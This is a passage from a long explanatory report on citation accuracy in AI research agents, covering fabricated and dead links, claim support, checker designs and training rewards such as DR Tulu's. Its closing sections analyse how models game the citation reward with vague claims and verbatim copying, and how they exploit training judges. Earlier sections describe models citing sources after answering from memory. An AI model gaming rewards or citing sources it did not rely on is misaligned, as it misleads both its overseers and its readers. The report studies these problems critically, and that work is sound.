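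fabricated = no archived copy − archived copy × (1 − *c*)/*c*.

If *c*, the archive's coverage of vanished pages, is 80 percent, the rate for OpenAI Deep Research falls from 3.5 to about 1.9 percent, and at 65 percent it falls to roughly zero. Gaps in the archive explain less of the rate for Gemini's agent, which falls only from 13.3 to 12.0 percent at 80 percent coverage. The archive would have to have missed 72 percent of the vanished pages to explain all of it. The four smaller OpenAI samples contain roughly 110 dead links in total, and the archive had none of the pages. Nearly all of those links were probably fabricated, unless something in their format, such as a tracking code, kept the archive from recognising them.

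Some fabrications may have escaped the count, though. The program did not count a link as dead if the site refused the request, as many academic publishers do with automated visitors. In a separate set of questions, Rao and colleagues opened a sample of refused links in a real browser and classified 99.7 percent as not dead. But for 84 percent of them, the browser also met a paywall or a block. That shows the site works, but a link to an invented article might give the same result. Because the count may be wrong in both directions and there is no good estimate of either error, the rates are better read as rough estimates than as lower bounds.

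### More questions and a link checker

The separate set contained 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and found that 8.2 percent of 168,021 links were dead. The share ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. For Claude, the share was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in medicine. These links came from the lists that the companies' search tools return, so some may lead to pages that the answers did not cite.

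Medical citations held up better in an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, who built SourceCheckup in 2025 to check them. Rao and colleagues report that models without web access in that study gave working links only 40 to 70 percent of the time, while models with retrieval did not fabricate any. Claude's 17.4 percent does not directly contradict this, because it includes real pages that had moved or closed, and medical sites change often as guidelines are updated.

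Rao and colleagues then gave the three models a link checker called urlhealth, which the models could use while answering to find and replace dead links. On 435 of the questions, they report that the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude. Their table of final results gives somewhat different figures. For GPT-5.1, it lists 0.6 percent of links as dead pages with an archived copy and 1.8 percent as probably fabricated, for a total of 2.4 percent. The totals for Gemini and Claude are 0.7 and 0.5 percent, so the claim of "under 1%" holds only for those two.

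The checker could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or requests failed. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links from the earlier run in a browser, 11 percent were dead. If the same share were dead after correction, each model's total would rise by one or two percentage points. The improvement is still large for a simple tool of 83 lines of code, but it depends on the model. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds.

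A working link can still lead to the wrong page, and many references in scientific writing have no link. Testing a reference without a link means searching for the work and comparing its details with those in the reference. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between inventing a reference, declining to answer, and naming a real paper but getting its details wrong. Correcting the reference can fix only the last of these.

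### Do the sources support the claims?

AI systems have improved faster at providing working links than at citing pages that support their claims. In a study published in May 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked. More than 80 percent led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims attached to them.

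Other tests have produced very different numbers. One is *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, which sells a deep research agent. It has 100 tasks based on requests from Perplexity's customers, each with a list of criteria that experts helped write.

| Test | Published | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | June 2025 | Linked statements that the page supports | 78 to 90% for four deep research agents; 39 to 94% for twelve models with search |
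| *DRACO* | February 2026 | Criteria for citing primary sources | 65% for the best system |
| Onweller and colleagues | May 2026 | Claims that the cited page supports | 39 to 77% for eleven commercial models; 24 to 51% for three open models |
| Hirsch and colleagues | August 2026 | Citation recall | 59%, 29% and 7% for three open-source systems |

In Du and colleagues' test, the cited pages supported 94 percent of linked statements from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer Claude models scored between 52 and 77 percent in Onweller and colleagues' test, but that test was stricter. It applied citations to earlier uncited sentences and counted a claim as failed whenever the judge's verdict was uncertain. The lower scores therefore don't show that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026. It is also unclear how well Du and colleagues' judge handled citations, because their main comparison with human experts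 concerned the overall quality of reports.

Dead links also make the older scores harder to interpret. Gemini's agent scored 81 percent on support in Du and colleagues' test, but Rao and colleagues found that 18.5 percent of its links were dead. If Du and colleagues excluded dead pages from their calculation, as Rao and colleagues' criticism implies, only about 66 percent of all its citations led to a page that supported the statement.

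The 65 percent that Rao and colleagues report in *DRACO* measures something different. About five of the roughly 39 criteria for each task concern citations, and they reward a report for citing the right primary documents, such as a company's official filings. A report could meet all of these and still misquote its other sources.

Perplexity's own agent had the highest overall score on *DRACO*, at 70.5 percent. This result calls for caution because the company chose the tasks and the judge, although some of its choices worked against its agent. It drew on requests where its customers had seemed unhappy with an earlier answer, and had experts revise any task on which its agent scored above 90 percent.

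Scores on *DRACO* have risen since, but the newer ones are hard to compare. Steel.dev, which collects published benchmark results, listed Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4 percent in June 2026. Anthropic ran that test and used another of its models as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent under the same judge, but only 58.8 percent when OpenRouter, another company, tested it with a Google model as the judge. Systems tend to rank in the same order when the judge changes, as they did in Perplexity's comparison. None of these results score citations separately, so they don't show whether the newer models cite more accurately. The newest models in Onweller and colleagues' study were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

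A report can also be informative while citing almost nothing. *DREAM* (2026) tested an open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it 58 for factuality but less than 5 for citation integrity, mainly because the agent rarely cited sources for its claims. A reader would have to find evidence for nearly every claim on their own.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two models could search. The cited pages supported 79 percent of GPT-5.4's claims when the limit was two tool calls (individual searches or page visits), 46 percent when it was ten, and 17 percent when it was 150. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell less, from 80 to 58 percent. The links still worked and led to relevant pages.

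Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, in which models mix up facts from different pages as the number of pages grows. That is plausible, but models that search more may also write longer reports with more specific claims and fewer citations per sentence. The program would then apply each citation to more sentences that the model did not mean it to cover. Researchers could separate the two explanations by fixing the length of the report, varying the number of source pages, and having people mark which sentences each citation covers.

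### Where errors enter a report

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. Some search and summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator directs them and assembles the report. An error in the report could come from any agent. Hirsch and colleagues looked for the source of each error in three open-source systems, using 20 tasks from Du and colleagues' benchmark.

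They started with a sentence in the report and checked whether the material the orchestrator had received supported it. If it did not, the orchestrator had made the claim up. If it did, they checked whether that material had citations and whether the orchestrator had passed them on. If both were true, they moved back to the agent that had written the material and repeated the test, until they found an error or reached an original page.

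This gives four kinds of error. Suppose a note contains "Only residents with very low levels had fewer colds", with a citation to Okafor. If the orchestrator writes that all residents had fewer colds, that is a hallucination, because nothing it received supports the sentence. If it copies the sentence but drops the citation, the output is uncited. If the note had no citation, the orchestrator should not have relied on it. If a sentence combines Okafor's result with another trial's but cites only one, its citations are insufficient.

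In AI-Q, Nvidia's system and the best of the three, the orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports. About 30 percent of its errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation problems. It was still one of the more accurate agents, with mistakes in 31 percent of its sampled sentences, compared with 71 percent for the agent that wrote notes from several sources. Many of the note-writer's mistakes never reached the report. Only 4 percent of short extracts from single pages had problems.

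TrajectoryKit, the system with the lowest citation recall, failed differently. Hallucinations made up 95 percent of the errors in its reports, and its orchestrator often invented a statistic and cited a real source for it. The orchestrator ran on a much smaller model than those of the other systems. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, but they did not test TrajectoryKit with a larger model.

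They then tried two small changes to AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the notes, and in the other, they told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, each change raised citation recall from about 65 to 70 percent without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 5 points. Precision also rose, from 88 to 94 percent with the extracts and to 91 percent with the instruction.

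### Did the answer depend on the source?

A citation can pass all these tests and still misrepresent where the claim came from. Suppose a model learned during training that vitamin D helps people with very low levels of it. A user asks about this, the search returns Okafor's trial, and the model writes what it would have written anyway and cites the trial. The citation is correct, but it lacks citation faithfulness because the statement did not depend on the source.

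One way to test for this is to remove Okafor's passage and run the model again with the same question and the remaining passages. If the sentence disappears, it probably depended on Okafor. If it stays, it probably came from the model's training or from another passage. Since a model's wording varies between runs, it is better to compare how probable the sentence is with and without the passage:

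effect of the passage = log P(sentence | question, all passages) − log P(sentence | question, all passages except Okafor).

If removing a passage lowers the probability of the model's answer from 0.30 to 0.02, the passage mattered a lot, whereas a drop to 0.28 means it hardly mattered. The test can go wrong when two passages contain the same fact, because removing either one leaves the other in place. A tester then has to remove both together, but ten passages can be kept or removed in 1,024 combinations, so trying a random sample is more practical. The tester also needs to control what the model reads, which people outside the company usually can't do with a commercial search product.

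Unfaithful citations may be common. According to Rao and colleagues, Wallat and colleagues, who gave the example of the biggest penguin, found that for up to 57 percent of citations, the model had answered from what it learned in training and then cited a document that seemed to match.

It isn't obvious that readers should mind if a model adds sources after writing a claim. People do this too, and Wikipedia's policy encourages it. Ines was trying to do it when she looked for a source for Tom's sentence about vitamin D. If Okafor's trial supports the sentence, a reader can verify it whatever the model relied on.

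Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the system will do next. A model that answers from memory may repeat an outdated claim even when the search returns newer evidence, and may cite that evidence because it is on the same subject. Faithfulness also matters when a journal retracts a paper. Running the system again without the paper should change an answer that depended on it, but a model that only added the citation after answering may repeat the claim and cite something else.

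## How can a system be built to give sources for what it says?

Developers can turn most of the rules that Wikipedia's editors follow into parts of an AI system. The table shows how, using Tom's sentence "Vitamin D supplements prevent colds" as an example.

| Community rule | Tom and Ines | Component of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever makes a claim carries the burden of proof | Tom must cite a source | "No source, no assertion": the system outputs a claim only with a source it has found |
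| Editors tag doubtful sentences "citation needed" | Ines tags the sentence | A detector of sentences that need support |
| Anyone may challenge a claim | Ines reads Okafor's trial and finds that it doesn't support the sentence | A separate model that checks each claim against its source |
| Editors remove what nobody can support | Ines deletes the sentence | A final step that deletes the claim, hedges it or marks it as unsourced |

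### Which sentences need a source?

Citing a source for "The capital of France is Paris" would slow a system down and waste the reader's time. In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) built an early detector of sentences that need a source. They drew up eight reasons to cite a source and five reasons not to, based on Wikipedia's written policies and the judgements of 36 editors. For example, editors should cite sources for quotations, statistics, surprising claims and scientific claims, but not for common knowledge or the plot of a novel in an article about that novel.

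The researchers trained the detector on sentences from "featured" articles, which editors rate most highly. They used 10,000 sentences with citations as examples that need a source and 10,000 without citations as examples that don't. The model reached an F1 score of 0.9. It learned to predict where careful editors put citations, which differs a little from where readers need them. Redi and colleagues mention earlier research showing that editors add citations mainly to protect text they expect others to remove.

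The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, now has a successor in operation, which Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, tested in ten languages. Wikipedia receives about six edits a second, and the foundation wanted each assessment within half a second on ordinary processors, so the team chose a small model. It reads a sentence with its neighbours, its section title and the language. It then scores the whole article:

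reference need = flagged uncited sentences / (cited sentences + flagged uncited sentences).

An article with 40 cited sentences and 10 flagged ones scores 10/50, or 0.2. The model skips sentences that already have a citation, so an article full of quotation errors could still get the best score, 0.

The detector also learns the citation habits of each language edition. In a typical featured article, editors cite sources for 40 to 57 percent of sentences in most of the ten languages but only 23 percent in German, partly because German articles often list their sources at the end. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) extends detection to smaller editions, though its languages still lean towards Indo-European ones.

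A chatbot's developer couldn't use such a detector unchanged. Wikipedia's editors often leave the opening of an article uncited because the sources appear further down, but a two-sentence answer has no later section where the sources could appear.

### Three ways to attach a source

Suppose a user asks about vitamin D and colds, and the system drafts the answer "Skin makes vitamin D in sunlight. Vitamin D supplements prevent colds." The system can search a collection that contains Okafor's trial and Brandt's survey but no textbook. The first sentence is true, but nothing in the collection supports it. Okafor's trial doesn't support the second sentence, because it found an effect only in people with very low vitamin D levels.

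In one design, the system searches for sources before the model writes its answer. The search returns a passage from Okafor, numbered 1, and a passage from Brandt, numbered 2. The model writes its answer from these passages and puts a passage number after each claim. Software rejects any number that isn't on the list and fills in the author and title from the database, so the model can't invent Harmon's article. The model can still put a 1 after the second sentence, which would be a quotation error, or a 2, which would point to weak evidence. If it follows its instructions strictly, it leaves out the sentence about sunlight.

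Another approach is to write first and search afterwards. RARR, a system from 2022, wrote questions about a finished draft, searched the web for answers, and edited the draft where the evidence contradicted it. This works with any model and uses what the model learned in training. The sources again come from a search, so the system can't make them up. However, a search for "vitamin D supplements prevent colds" favours pages with similar wording. Brandt's conclusion matches that wording exactly, while Okafor's more informative result matches less well. Any sentence left unedited also lacks citation faithfulness, because the model wrote it before the search.

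A stricter design makes the model supply a verbatim quotation for each claim, and software checks that the quotation appears in the source. GopherCite went further and prevented the model from generating a quotation that wasn't in the source. This rules out invented quotations as well as invented sources, but an exact quotation can still leave out an important condition. Suppose Okafor wrote, "Residents who began with very low levels had fewer colds than the control group." The model could quote only "had fewer colds than the control group", and the software would find a match. Requiring whole sentences would show the reader the condition in this case, but authors often put a condition in the next sentence. Requiring quotations also makes it hard to summarise, because if twelve trials point one way and three the other, there may be no sentence to quote that says so.

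All of these designs depend on what is in the collection they search. If it includes entries that Google Scholar creates from papers' reference lists, the system could retrieve a record of an article that does not exist.

### Passage identifiers in a commercial system

Anthropic's Claude combines numbered passages with exact quotation, according to Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (July 2026). Claude's software splits the retrieved material into chunks and gives each a unique identifier. The model writes the identifiers of the chunks that support its claims, and the software turns them into links. With a feature called Citations, the software also copies the chunk's text into the answer, so the model cannot misquote it.

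Pleias-RAG, a family of small open models, generates supporting quotations as it writes the answer. This lets it quote only the relevant words instead of a ready-made chunk of text, but Creative Commons notes that the quotations may not match the source perfectly. A developer could catch most mismatches by searching the source for each quotation.

By default, Claude cites chunks selectively. Other products often cite nothing, and Creative Commons cites a study in which more than 30 percent of answers from leading models with search had no attribution. The researchers blamed design choices as well as technical limits, since the best systems did much better. OpenEvidence, a product for doctors, also restricts its searches to vetted medical literature. This restriction would probably exclude Brandt, which a passage identifier can't do.

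### OpenScholar, step by step

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington built OpenScholar, a system that answers questions about scientific literature. Asai, He and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026.

The developers collected 45 million open-access papers and cut them into about 234 million passages of 250 words. When a question arrives, the system finds the 100 passages closest to it in meaning and adds papers from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and from a web search of academic sites. A second model then scores each passage's relevance by processing it together with the question. The system keeps the ten best passages, at most three from any one paper, and gives some preference to frequently cited papers.

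The language model writes a draft from these passages, with a citation marker for each passage it uses. It then writes up to three comments on the draft. If the question is about vitamin D, one comment might be that the answer covers only nursing homes and should include trials in children. If something is missing, the model also writes a search query, and the system retrieves more passages. The model revises the answer once for each comment.

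Finally, the model adds missing citations to the statements that need support. Asai and colleagues don't describe a step that deletes a claim when no passage supports it, so the system may still make claims without a source. The same model writes and checks the answer, so the check isn't independent.

To see which steps matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured citation F1 on computer science questions:

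| Version | Full system | Without the relevance scoring | Without self-criticism | Without the citation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using GPT-4o | 39.5 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 30.6 |
| Using a small model trained for the task | 47.9 | 28.2 | 50.2 | 44.0 |

Choosing better passages improved the citations far more than checking them afterwards. Self-criticism helped GPT-4o, but the small model scored slightly higher without it.

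The researchers found no fabricated citations from the small version in computer science or biomedicine, while 79 percent of the references from GPT-4o without search were fabricated in computer science and 95 percent in biomedicine. Yet the small version's F1 score was only 47.9, so support for its claims remained a large problem even without fabricated citations. The true figure may be higher, because Asai and colleagues scored each sentence separately, and some sentences relied on a citation in a neighboring sentence.

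### Would experts rather read it?

Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions in their fields, taking an average of 56 minutes per answer. Sixteen experts, including those 12, then compared the written answers with OpenScholar's, and nobody judged answers to their own questions. They preferred the small version of OpenScholar to the human writers 51 percent of the time, and the GPT-4o version 70 percent of the time. They preferred GPT-4o without search 32 percent of the time.

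OpenScholar's answers were much longer than the human answers, which may have swayed the experts. In the preprint, they were 2.0 and 2.4 times as long. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives averages from the published paper of 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the human answers, which would make them 3.4 and 1.7 times as long.

Asai and colleagues tested the effect of length by having GPT-4o condense 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words. Experts preferred the short version or called it a tie 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the full-length answers to all the questions. Length therefore doesn't explain much of the preference. The condensed answers may still have had an advantage, since they could include the best points from a longer text.

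A bigger worry is that the experts spent an average of five minutes per comparison, which is long enough to see which answer covers more but not to open the sources. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have paid more attention to the writing than to the citations. The experts mentioned citations as a reason for their choice in only 9 percent of a sample of 59 written explanations. The evaluation is good evidence that researchers found the answers useful, but it does little to show that the citations were sound.

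The comparison with GPT-4o is also dated, because the researchers used the May 2024 version without search, and current commercial systems can search the web. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) reports that OpenScholar has led to newer tools, including the report writer in Asta, Ai2's research assistant. OpenScholar's creators stress that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026).

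### Adding a challenger

Ines's checks are useful partly because she and Tom are different people. Developers can imitate this by having a separate system do the checking. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to verify whether claims match the works they cite. Developers can also use the same model for checking but have it look at new evidence.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) applies the second approach to questions about cancer treatment. The system retrieves passages from medical guidelines, and GPT-4o writes an answer and splits it into single claims, typically seven. For each claim, the system searches the guidelines again, and the model labels the claim true or false. The model rewrites the false claims and checks them again, up to three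 times, before it rewrites the whole answer. Searching again for each claim worked better than reusing the original passages. The question also counts as a source, so the system doesn't reject a patient's age just because no guideline mentions it.

Medical experts compared the answers before and after checking. On 40 real cases that hospital specialists had discussed, half of the answers improved and 7.5 percent got worse. On three sets of more straightforward questions, between 8 and 20 percent improved and between 0 and 8 percent got worse. Vladika and colleagues suggest that the real cases left more room for improvement because no guideline passage answered them directly. However, a single scientist judged the real cases, under supervision, while four physicians independently judged the main test set.

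The 80 percent hallucination detection rate in the paper's abstract comes from one model, MedGemma 27B, on the 50 questions the researchers had used to tune the system. With GPT-4o, the rates on the four sets were 50, 38, 25 and 0 percent. These figures mean little, because hallucinations made up at most about 2 percent of the claims, roughly ten or fewer in each set. The detection rate for false claims of all kinds is more informative, and it was between 46 and 52 percent on the three sets not used for tuning.

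Self-refine, a simpler method in which a model criticizes its whole answer and then rewrites it, sometimes did better than claim-by-claim checking. On an automatically scored benchmark of medical cases, claim-by-claim checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while self-refine raised it to 28.3. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, claim-by-claim checking gained 4.4 points and self-refine only 0.8. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers therefore has more to gain from checking each claim. Even with a large model, claim-by-claim checking has the advantage of linking each claim to a guideline passage, though the first passage the system chose was the right one only 75 percent of the time.

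### Support with conditions

Okafor's trial supports the claim for some people, so a checker that can only answer "true" or "false" handles it badly. *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) describes a University of Auckland system of the same name, designed to search Semantic Scholar for papers on a user's claim and judge whether each one supports or refutes it, fully or conditionally. The system also records the conditions, such as a small sample or a study in mice, and whether the relevant sentence reports a main finding or only background. The user sees the exact sentence and the paragraph around it. For Okafor's trial, a good result would be "conditionally supports", with very low vitamin D levels as the condition.

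The evaluation covered 60 claims, including "Vitamin D supplements prevent respiratory infections", with five sources for each. Two science graduates checked the resulting attributions, about 300 per system.

| Share judged correct | SciTrue | GPT-4o with search | Perplexity Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited article contains the statement | 96.7% | 74.8% | 81.0% |
| The system identified the context and conditions | 95.3% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
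| The source is an academic paper | 94.2% | 48.2% | 43.8% |
| The system reported the source's standing correctly | 92.8% | 5.6% | 7.5% |

The last two rows mostly reflect how the systems were designed. SciTrue searches only academic papers, while its competitors searched the whole web. The last row measures whether a system gave roughly the right citation count and journal impact factor, which SciTrue can display where its database has them.

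The second row also needs adjusting. When a cited article did not contain the statement, the graduates' form automatically recorded a failure on context as well. Among statements that the articles did contain, SciTrue got the context right about 99 percent of the time, GPT-4o 73 percent and Perplexity 64 percent. SciTrue's advantage on the kind of error that Okafor represents is still large. But both competitors are old, and SciTrue's developers wrote the test, so a comparison with current systems could come out differently.

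Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge the outputs for ten of the claims, and its judgements agreed only weakly with the graduates'. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of accessing and reading the full articles.

### Trading errors for omissions

A stricter checker lets fewer false claims through, but it also rejects more true ones. Vladika and colleagues measured this tradeoff when they varied the number of worked examples in their prompts. With no examples, the checker caught 44 percent of false claims, and 95 percent of the claims it flagged were false. With one example, the figures were 62 and 71 percent, and with four they were 78 and 61 percent.

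Suppose that a system deletes everything the checker flags. In the set used for these tests, about 8 percent of claims were false, so take 1,000 claims of which 80 are false:

| Examples in the prompt | False claims deleted | True claims deleted | False claims left | Share of remaining claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 2 | 45 | 4.7% |
| One | 50 | 20 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Four | 62 | 40 | 18 | 2.0% |

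Going from one example to four removes about 13 more false claims, but also 20 more true ones. This is worthwhile if a false claim does more than one and a half times as much harm as a true claim does good. Vladika and colleagues chose four. Their system rewrites flagged claims instead of deleting them, so a false alarm usually uses some computing time but leaves the true claim in place.

A system should be stricter about which claims it includes when a mistake would do more harm. The threshold can be calculated in the same way as Kalai and colleagues' penalties for wrong answers. If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should include a dose only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. For a student collecting ideas for an essay, the harm from a wrong claim might only equal the benefit of a right one, and a threshold of 50 percent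 would be enough. A single threshold for every user will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

A system can also decline to answer a question at all. When Menick and colleagues had GopherCite decline the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80 to 90 percent for factual questions and from 67 to 80 percent for explanations. Declining helps more where the system makes more mistakes. Out of 100 factual questions, it removes about 13 bad answers and 20 good ones, while out of 100 explanations it removes about 20 bad answers and 13 good ones.

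### When the source is out of reach

Checking also takes time and money. Vladika and colleagues' method generates about ten times as much text as the first answer alone. Deep research agents take 5 to 30 minutes, according to the OpenAI page that Tan and colleagues cite, which is too slow for a doctor with a patient in the room. But OpenScholar's small version cost an estimated 0.3 cents per question, so a system with several rounds of revision can still be cheap.

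Paywalls are harder to get around. OpenScholar uses the full text only of open-access papers and at most the abstracts of others. Tan and colleagues warn that SciTrue may miss papers that are paywalled or absent from Semantic Scholar. If 10 percent of the 920 true claims in the example have their only source behind a paywall, "no source, no assertion" would delete 92 of them, more than twice as many as the strictest checker deletes by mistake. Improving the checker wouldn't prevent these deletions. The rule also makes a system more likely to cite an open-access paper that repeats the finding in its introduction, and that paper may have misreported it.

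Deleting the claim is the safest response when a mistake could hurt someone. Hedging works if it narrows the claim to what the source found, as in "One trial found fewer colds among nursing-home residents with very low vitamin D levels." Merely adding "may" to Tom's sentence makes it easier to support but less informative.

Marking a claim as unsourced keeps it in the answer and leaves the reader to check it. A useful mark would include what the search found. "Skin makes vitamin D in sunlight" might get the note "no source in this collection", while a finding from a paywalled journal might get "source found, but only the abstract was readable". A reader with a library card could then look for the full article.

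## Can a model be trained to cite honestly?

An honest citation should at least point to a source that supports the claim, and ideally to one the model relied on. Developers first tried to train for this by asking people which of two sourced answers they preferred. More recently they have used judge models to score the citations, which is faster and lets them specify the scoring criteria.

### Learning from preferences

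For WebGPT in 2021, Nakano and colleagues trained a model to imitate people who searched the web and collected quotations. They then had raters compare pairs of answers, each with its quotations, and trained a separate reward model on the raters' choices. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time.

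Menick and colleagues used a similar method for GopherCite in 2022. Their raters compared answers, each with a quotation, and judged whether each answer was plausible and supported. The researchers used their reward model both to choose among candidate answers and to guide reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely.

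Menick and colleagues warned that a supported claim can still be false, and that a single quotation can't show how a conclusion follows from several pieces of evidence. They added that a quotation may be cherry-picked, since one study can look compelling to a reader who doesn't know that others failed to replicate it. It may also present one side of a contested question as the answer. Raters who see only the quotation will usually miss these problems, so training a model on their preferences does little to prevent them.

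### DR Tulu's citation reward

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) describe an open deep research agent with 8 billion parameters, which they first released in November 2025. The open agents they compared it with gave no citations, because their developers had trained them mainly on questions with short answers.

DR Tulu's main reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A separate citation reward uses the identifiers that the search tools attach to each passage they return:

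1. Software extracts the claims from the answer, with the identifiers that each one cites.
2. If a claim has citations, a judge model reads the cited passages together and sets the support score *r* to 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none.
3. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. If it did, *r* is 0. If not, *r* is 1.
4. The relevance score *p* is 1 if the cited passages bear on the claim and 0 if they don't. An uncited claim gets 1.
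5. Each claim's score is 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0. *F* is the average over all the claims.
6. *v* is the share of cited identifiers that belong to passages the search returned. It is 0 if the answer cites nothing.

The citation reward is then

0.6 × *F* + 0.4 × *v*.

This is the F1 score from the tests of citations, calculated claim by claim, with a bonus for identifiers that exist. Suppose a user asks whether vitamin D prevents colds, and the model's answer makes four claims:

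| Claim | Citation | *r* | *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin makes vitamin D in sunlight | A textbook | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Okafor's trial had 600 participants | Okafor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vitamin D supplements prevent colds | Okafor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Daily supplements are safe for older people | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average is 0.67. Both identifiers exist, so *v* is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80. If the model had also cited an identifier that the search never returned, *v* would fall to 2/3 and the reward to 0.67.

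### What changed during training

Shao and colleagues tested the model on 100 questions about scientific literature. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives results on the same test for two earlier checkpoints, which make it possible to follow the citations through training:

| Stage | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model with search | Not yet used | 53.7 | 40.3 | 42.8 |
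| After imitating example answers | Not yet used | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | On until step 650 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| 1,900 steps | Off | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| 4,000 steps | On again from step 3,350 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 |

Citations improved greatly in the first 1,000 steps. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers in training, but a Gemini model scored this test, so the improvement was not limited to satisfying the training judge.

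It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward, since the rubric reward was active throughout. Shao and colleagues trained two copies of the model from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The copy without it averaged slightly higher across four benchmarks, at 61.2 against 60.6. They concluded that the rubrics produced most of the overall gains. But both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, and measuring what those steps contributed would require a run without the reward from the start.

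Shao and colleagues turned the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped improving and judging was slowing training dramatically. Each step produced 256 answers, and the finished model gives about 36 citations per answer. If each citation needs one verdict on support and another on relevance, the judge would have to give about 18,000 verdicts per step.

They turned it back on when they saw citations getting worse. Precision recovered, but recall ended 4.5 points below its level at 1,000 steps, while the rubric score had risen by 7.6 points. Recall may have ended lower because the model had learned to include more of what a good answer needs, and some of those claims were harder to support. With only 100 questions, though, differences of a few points could be partly chance.

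### A higher score for a worse answer

Suppose the model instead answers the vitamin D question: "Skin makes vitamin D in sunlight. Okafor's trial had 600 participants. Researchers have studied whether vitamin D affects colds." It cites the textbook for the first sentence and Okafor for the other two. Every claim scores 1 and both identifiers exist, so the citation reward rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

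This answer is useless to someone deciding whether to take vitamin D. It drops the claim about safety, which needed a source the model didn't have. It replaces the claim about preventing colds with one too vague to be wrong, and its other citations support facts that few people would dispute.

An answer that correctly reported fewer colds among residents with very low vitamin D levels would also score 1.00, so the reward doesn't penalize careful reporting. But specific claims are riskier. If the judge fully accepts 80 percent of them and rejects the rest, they score 0.8 on average, while the vague sentence always scores 1.

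The formula has other weaknesses. If the original answer had four more sentences that need no source, such as advice to ask a doctor, the average would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 and the reward to 0.90, even though no citation had improved. An irrelevant citation doesn't lower the score when it accompanies a relevant one, because the judge reads all of a claim's passages together. And if the model wrote only that it had found no good evidence, without a citation, it would get at most 0.60, while an answer in which every claim was half supported would get 0.80. Like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised, the formula can therefore give a doubtful answer a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

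The rubric is the main protection against all this. If one criterion requires the answer to report who benefited in Okafor's trial, the vague answer loses points. Shao and colleagues also update the rubrics during training. Another model compares eight answers to the same question and writes new criteria that separate the better ones from the worse, including negative criteria for bad habits. These criteria can catch a trick only if some of the eight answers use it and others don't, because the software discards any criterion on which all the answers score the same.

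### Which tricks have researchers seen?

The tricks in the vitamin D example follow from the formula, but Shao and colleagues do not report measuring any of them. They mention another trick, copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, and argue that negative criteria can suppress it. They give no figures for how often it happened.

In a small experiment without search, the researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, and some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code. A fixed rubric had no criterion against this, but the updated rubrics soon did, and the code became rarer. Updated rubrics can therefore catch a fault nobody anticipated, though irrelevant code is much easier to spot than a missing claim.

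Another, less direct sign of reward hacking came from a model that skipped the stage of imitating example answers. It earned the highest reward in training but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have exploited the training judge's preferences, but they did not separate this from the effect of the benchmarks' different criteria.

### Searching without using the results

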